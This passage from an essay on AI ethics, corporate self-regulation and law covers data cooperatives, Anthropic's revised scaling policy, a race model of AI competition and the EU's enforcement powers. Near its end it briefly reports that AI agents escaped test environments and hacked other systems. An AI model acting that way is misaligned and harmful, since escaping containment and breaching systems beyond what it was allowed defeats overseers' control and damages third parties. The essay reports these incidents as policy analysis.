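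Funding looks like the proposal's most serious weakness, and European law already restricts some of the alternatives. Benthall and Shekman explain that the European Union's Data Governance Act of 2022 lets intermediaries use the data they collect only for the intermediation service. In a paper whose abstract appears in the Living Library's *Neutrality and competitiveness of data intermediaries under the DGA*, Santiago Andrés Azcoitia explores changes to the Act, or readings of it, that would make intermediaries both neutral and economically viable.

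Size is a different problem. The cooperative needs access to recommendations to reorder them, but a platform loses almost nothing by refusing a body with ten thousand members. *Data protection beyond data rights* describes the Data Governance Act as the first legislation to enable third-party data governance. But the Act deals with data about people, so it helps the cooperative more with the data its members give out than with the recommendations they receive. A much larger body could bargain. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) argues for coalitions of information producers and calls for policy support for the trusted intermediaries that would represent them. But each member of a body with ten million has very little say, and may begin to feel like a user again.

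Cooperatives can run AI. Hypha's *The Other AI* mentions READ Coop, which looks after Transkribus, a project that transcribes documents with AI. The cooperative's members presumably agree that a good transcription is accurate. People who share only a dislike of the recommendations they receive would find it harder to agree on what to do about them.

Most members of a cooperative could not check a ranking system themselves. They would have to hire engineers, who would know far more than the members and might serve their own interests. Under the 2021 design, members govern themselves and can sack the engineers, but this does not help them notice when they should. Benthall's later work with Shekman offers a better answer. Fiduciary duties exist because people depend on experts whose work they cannot fully specify in advance, and these duties allow a court to review the expert's conduct afterwards.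 A cooperative would do well to place its staff under such duties, so that it depends on binding rules as well as a good purpose.

Members will also disagree with each other. Item X's rating of 2 could be the average from eight people who gave it 1 and a ninth who gave it 10. A separate ranking for each member would satisfy the ninth, but it would not help with decisions members must make together, such as whether to release everyone's data for medical research. Voting settles such questions but means overruling somebody. Benthall and Shekman describe a duty of impartiality, under which a fiduciary may give people's interests different weights but may not let favouritism or self-interest influence the weighting. That duty would stop the managers from rigging the outcome, but it does not specify the right weights.

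The cooperative's purpose can also be bad. Its members might vote to fill its feeds with abuse of a minority, and its AI would then be as unethical as that purpose. Benthall and Goldenfein explain where an AI system gets its purpose, but someone still has to judge which purposes are good.

### Green, Bietti and Viljoen

Three articles in a 2021 special issue of the *Journal of Social Computing* address the same dispute from different perspectives. All three authors had taken part in a Harvard working group on ethical technology. Their likely views of the Benthall and Goldenfein paper are inferred from their arguments.

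Green (2021), in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, argues that ethics as technology companies practise it is toothless, focuses too narrowly on engineers and their designs, and gives way to corporate incentives. Green cites a count of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, more than a third of them from the US and the UK and none from Africa or South America. The guidelines broadly agree on principles such as transparency and fairness, but Green considers this agreement superficial because the conflicts return as soon as anyone tries to apply the principles. For Green, the important question is who gets to define ethics.

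Green would accept most of Benthall and Goldenfein's diagnosis, since they too shift attention from a system's design to the organisation behind it. But Green treats ethics as still contested, and describes technology workers organising against military and immigration contracts. On that view, people inside a company can challenge its purpose. Green would probably also want the cooperative to be part of a wider political programme, in which changing who runs the video rankings would be a rather small part. Green (2018) had already argued in *Data Science as Political Action* that data scientists should embrace politics, because ethics training and principles are ill-equipped to deal with social justice.

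Bietti, who warned against "ethics bashing", would agree that a company can bend ethical language to its own purposes, but she would deny that this makes moral reasoning useless. The abusive cooperative is a good reason to side with her. Benthall and Goldenfein do not claim that moral reasoning is useless either. They attack the liberal ethics behind existing regulation, and their own conclusion uses the word "ethical". Anyone who reads them as replacing ethics with organisational design makes the mistake Bietti describes. Her later work is close to theirs in one respect. The abstract of *The Data-Attention Imperative*, as given in The Living Library, describes attention as a relationship between people and their environment, shaped by social and economic conditions. That description fits well with a body that governs its members' information environment.

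Salomé Viljoen's *The Promise and Limits of Lawfulness* examines the demand for law in place of ethics. The special issue's editors summarise its argument as follows: law, much like ethics, is contested, and it has structured the ethical crises in technology. Viljoen would therefore welcome the refusal to treat existing law as the cure. She might object to the poster's claim that the digital economy has "transcended" the idea of agency in law, which suggests that law merely failed to keep up. If law helped build the platforms' power, for instance through property, contract and company law, it was involved from the start. The talk notice is closer to her position because it partly blames a "neoliberal legal configuration".

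Viljoen (2021) proposes a remedy that goes further than a cooperative, calling in the *Yale Law Journal* for a move from individual data rights to "more democratic institutions of data governance". Viljoen thanks Goldenfein, Green and Bietti, among many others, for their help. An attention cooperative is democratic only for its members. The video company could go on showing item X to everyone else, but a public institution with legal powers could stop it.

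## 2023 to 2026: how voluntary commitments and binding rules have fared

In August 2023, a group of Australian researchers, including Goldenfein, told their government that Australia often lacked both the rules and the enforcement that public institutions need to stop a company. The researchers belonged to the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S), a publicly funded research network, and were responding to a government consultation on safe and responsible AI. Kimberlee Weatherall of the University of Sydney led the work, and 27 others contributed. *ADM+S submission to the Safe and responsible AI in Australia discussion paper* (Weatherall, Bednarz and colleagues, 2023) warns against assuming that every contributor agrees with every point. It therefore gives the centre's collective view, which may differ from Goldenfein's.

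The government was considering a risk-based approach, in which companies identify the dangers of their own systems and take precautions to match. The centre gave this qualified support but said the approach needed an "or what?", meaning liability for a company that takes no precautions and a credible threat of enforcement. Australians with a privacy or discrimination complaint generally had to take it first to an overworked regulator, which would try to settle it by mediation. Mediation may satisfy the person who complained, but it sets no precedent and can leave the faulty system running.

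Suppose an insurer's pricing software overcharges 100,000 customers by $20 each. If 50 of them notice and get refunds, the insurer pays back $1,000 and keeps $1,999,000. A class action could recover the whole $2 million. The centre wanted more class actions, individual rights to sue, and standing for advocacy groups. It expected lawsuits to remain rare but thought the possibility of one would change every firm's calculations.

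The submission also notes that whoever is best placed to assess a system's risk may have a reason to underestimate it. Rules that apply only to "AI" encourage firms to argue that their systems aren't AI, as experience in New South Wales suggested. *ADM+S research cited in Australian Government’s Interim Response* (Campbell, 2024) reports that the government cited the submission in its interim response, though it had more than 500 submissions to consider.

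### Company money and company data

Goldenfein had already examined some of the groups that might press for better enforcement. In *Tech money in civil society* (2022), he and Monique Mann traced the money that large technology companies give to digital rights organisations. Mann, a criminologist, was then vice chair of one such organisation, the Australian Privacy Foundation. Some of the money is donated, and some comes from class-action settlements, in which a court may approve payments to non-profits when it isn't practical to pay every victim. According to the article's notes, the Digital Trust Foundation, which distributed settlement money, paid $100,000 each to the American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Electronic Privacy Information Center.

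Goldenfein and Mann suggest that these relationships encourage campaigners to ask for more individual control over data, a demand that plays down the conflict between platforms and their users. They concede that they cannot show the link directly. Settlement money is also weak evidence of patronage, since companies pay it because they were sued. And campaigners might favour individual control anyway, as plenty of privacy lawyers do. It would help to compare the demands of groups that take the money with those of groups that refuse it.

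Goldenfein's 2025 article "Data or content?" is about the material that companies use to train AI. Publishers and record labels call it content, which copyright protects. AI companies prefer to call it data, which would leave it governed by trade secrecy and loosely enforced data protection law. In a lawsuit against Udio, which makes an AI music generator, record labels allege that the company copied their recordings. Udio answers that its model holds only statistical information about musical styles. Goldenfein thinks both descriptions are true, because a song expresses something to listeners and also contains patterns that a machine can extract.

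In 2023 and 2024, without waiting for the courts, AI companies made dozens of confirmed deals with publishers, reportedly worth more than $350 million, and Reddit was selling access to its users' comments for around $60 million a year. Publishers are therefore becoming data brokers, and academic presses have asked authors to amend old contracts so that the presses can license their books for AI training. The University of Melbourne lists a research grant for Goldenfein on the growth and governance of these markets, dated 2027.

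In this account, the law helps decide which industry gets paid, and each side argues for the legal category that suits its business. Neither category seems likely to do much for the people who wrote the Reddit comments, who could get nothing even if a court sided entirely with the publishers. This is an inference, but it fits Goldenfein's general view of existing law.

### What ethics staff were able to do

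Two interview studies looked inside companies. Hirsch, Bartley and colleagues (2024), in *Business Data Ethics*, asked why firms would go beyond what the law required. Between September 2017 and March 2019, they interviewed 23 people, mostly senior managers and the lawyers and consultants who advised them. The interviews lasted 75 minutes on average. They then sent a survey to 246 companies through five trade associations and think tanks. Fifty-one replied, and 24 of those completed it.

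The companies' reasons "largely spring from their own strategic interests". They wanted to protect their reputations, prepare for regulation, keep staff, make better decisions about risk and gain an advantage over competitors, though some also mentioned corporate values. Hirsch and colleagues compare this to the "social license to operate", the public acceptance that a mine or factory needs beyond its legal permits. These findings are good evidence for Leung's claim that self-interest can produce voluntary restraint.

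The survey also suggests that corporate restraint may be weakest on manipulation and job losses, which worried respondents much less than privacy, bias, errors and opacity. Both can be profitable, so this is roughly what one would expect from the argument from shareholder value. But many respondents were privacy officers, who would naturally think of privacy first. The sample also favoured large firms already interested in the subject, and a gift from Facebook paid for part of the research.

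Ethical principles alone did not settle the hard cases. Hirsch and colleagues describe a credit card company that cut the credit limits of customers who paid for marriage counselling, after finding that they defaulted more often. A principle of doing good might support the cut because it keeps people out of debt, or oppose it because it discourages counselling. The US Federal Trade Commission's complaint against the company alleged that it had misrepresented the scoring model, but did not challenge the model's use.

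Hirsch and colleagues heard mainly from senior people, so they could not tell whether a company's policies affected its engineers' daily work. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) examined that question. Three of the four authors were at Stanford and one was at Google Research. They contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours at industry talks and workshops. Many of the people they contacted declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements.

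Colleagues were usually friendly to the ethics workers, who nevertheless struggled to change products because they had little authority. Three obstacles kept coming up:

- **Launches.** Product managers controlled time and money, and teams often asked for an ethics review only when a model was nearly ready to ship.
- **Metrics.** Companies rewarded growth and revenue. One intern had to look for proof that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by restricting it, and never saw evidence that strong.
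- **Reorganisations.** The same intern had three bosses in three months, which made it hard to learn what earlier teams had already tried.

One worker, Kate, rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams and offered to help them "make a better product". That is a sensible way to persuade colleagues, but it only works for problems that make the product worse. It wouldn't work for a system that is very good at keeping people watching videos they regret, because its product manager wouldn't consider that a defect.

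Ali and colleagues call the gap between a company's stated policy and its practice or results "decoupling". They cite *Economies of virtue* (2021), by Thao Phan, Goldenfein, Mann and Declan Kuch, among works arguing that companies bring ethics research in-house to tame it and protect their reputations. Ali and colleagues are less cynical. They report that determined individuals sometimes got products changed, and that a few companies had begun to require impact assessments early in development. The workers agreed that regulation would make executives take ethics seriously, especially if it carried fines, but some feared clumsy rules, such as one forcing every platform to collect demographic data.

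Both studies describe companies before most AI-specific law took effect, and neither can show how common its findings were. But they explain how a company can employ sincere people to work on ethics and still change very little.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had given a much more specific promise than Google did in its 2018 principles. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 defined levels of dangerous capability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and set safeguards for each. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026.

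Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, the levels were harder to detect than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models exist. Second, governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the stricter requirements were impossible for any company to meet alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research institute RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

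Anthropic also argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). An executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

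The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances, and a roadmap of safety goals. It will grade its own progress towards those goals, which it says are not "hard commitments".

Goldenfein is not known to have commented on this decision or on the European Commission's new powers over AI companies, so applying the criticism to either is an inference. The old policy was certainly more than ethics washing. It led Anthropic to build filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and the company activated that level of safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. California, New York and the European Union then began to require developers to publish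 such frameworks, much as US policy on DNA orders had followed the voluntary screening that Leung described.

The pause was different because it could have cost Anthropic a great deal. By its own account, the company had met the earlier requirements at reasonable cost. It rewrote the policy before reaching the levels that might have forced it to stop, so its most expensive promise was never tested. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends the change and points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if rivals made no similar commitments. That is a good answer to the charge that the company broke its word, but it also means the public never had a guarantee. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows four more revisions by 8 July.

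### What competition does to a careful company

Anthropic's explanation raises a problem for Benthall and Goldenfein's argument. If competition forces a company to drop a safety promise, a company with better purposes might have to drop it too.

Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn model this pressure in the working paper *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, summarised by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do a wide range of mental work at or beyond human level. The economists assume that companies see enormous value in building it first, and that an unsafe system might cause a catastrophe that harms everyone. Each company must divide its resources between speed and safety.

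When more companies enter the race, each devotes a larger share of its resources to speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Companies may keep racing even when they expect AGI to do more harm than good. An invented case with two identical companies, much simpler than the paper's model, illustrates why. Winning is worth 100. If there is a catastrophe, each company loses 300, even if it stayed out of the race. The chance of catastrophe is 20% if one company races and 30% if both do. If both race and no catastrophe occurs, each has an even chance of winning.

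| Payoff to company A | B races | B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| A races | −55 | 20 |
| A stays out | −60 | 0 |

If both race, A expects to gain 35 from its chance of winning (70% × 50% × 100) and lose 90 from the risk of catastrophe (30% × 300), for a total of −55. Staying out while B races is worse, at −60, because A bears the risk but can't win the prize. If B stays out, A also does better by racing. The same is true for B, so both race and get −55, although both would have preferred that neither race, which would have given each of them 0.

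A rule that stops both companies would therefore make both better off, so AI executives have a selfish reason to ask for regulation while they spend billions on the race. Leung expected companies to behave well because they rely on the world existing, but the companies in this example race even though they rely on it.

The paper also finds that if one company can convincingly commit to going more slowly and carefully, its rivals should slow down too. This seems to count against Anthropic's claim that acting alone is futile or worse. But rivals had little reason to believe in a pause that Anthropic could revise at any time, and a binding rule or an enforceable contract would have been more believable. Anthropic's argument also depends on its being more careful than the companies that would overtake it, but in the invented case the two companies are identical and the risk falls when one drops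 out.

The operator's purpose still matters in the model. A government-sponsored project that put safety before speed could make the whole race safer, partly by encouraging private companies to be more cautious. Benthall and Goldenfein would presumably welcome that finding, but the economists also see a case for limiting the number of competitors and giving those that remain more resources, which they would find harder to accept. That might reduce the risk of catastrophe while increasing the private concentration of power that Benthall and Goldenfein criticise. The model cannot determine which matters more. It also contains no data on how strongly real companies respond to one another, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

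### The European Commission's new powers

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose AI models. According to The Next Web's August article *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, the Commission can evaluate a model, restrict its sale, and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Australian researchers had asked for this kind of consequence for non-compliance.

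The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, but could not use these powers until more than five years later. Leung's complaint that legislation falls behind technology looks fair here, although Anthropic's original policy lasted less than half that time.

By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they test and contain their models, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month. Some lawyers argue that the Act exempts research and so does not cover such testing. If they are right, the Commission's strong powers under the Act do not apply to these incidents.

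The size of a fine also matters less than the chance of having to pay it. A company with a turnover of €10 billion faces a maximum fine of €300 million. If it puts the chance of that fine at 10%, the expected cost is €30 million, so an early launch worth €50 million is still profitable. At 20%, the expected cost rises to €60 million, which is more than the launch is worth. Losing access to the European market would be much harder to treat as a business expense, so the power to remove that access may deter companies more than the fines do.

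Australian agencies' poor disclosure under an old freedom of information law shows that a binding statute can achieve little. Hirsch and colleagues add that law relies on responsible management by the companies it regulates, because no legislature can anticipate every use of a fast-changing technology. That is a good reason for companies to keep ethics staff after a law takes effect. The workers whom Ali and colleagues interviewed would probably have found their jobs easier if they could have pointed to the risk of a fine.

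### Hartzog and colleagues on the choice of law

Legal scholars Hartzog, Richards and colleagues, in *Against AI Half Measures* (2025), call ethical principles "a poor substitute for laws" and argue that they can delay real rules by giving an illusion of progress. Companies readily promise to avoid practices that were never part of their business, and say nothing about dubious but profitable ones. The scholars still consider voluntary codes worth pursuing, as long as nobody mistakes them for the goal.

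Goldenfein agrees with much of this. Hartzog and colleagues also doubt that transparency, bias tests or individual control over data will be enough, and they warn that a more accurate system may be more dangerous because powerful people will find it more useful. They want lawmakers to ask whether some systems should exist at all. Goldenfein similarly advises officials to learn to judge whether a system is desirable before they buy it.

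Goldenfein differs from Hartzog and colleagues mainly over how far law itself is part of the problem. Hartzog and colleagues know that companies have reduced privacy law to box-ticking, and they propose stronger law, including duties of loyalty and care, design rules, outright bans and a right for individuals to sue. Goldenfein's criticism goes further into the law's foundations. Even a tough statute could still be built around the individual, or require a form of human oversight that lets managers shift the blame.

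A duty of loyalty, like the fiduciary duties that Benthall and Shekman describe, would avoid some of this. It would help less with a race between AI companies, because most of the people at risk would be strangers to whom no company had promised anything. Hartzog and colleagues' bans and design rules look more useful for protecting those strangers, provided a regulator can enforce them against every competitor at once.
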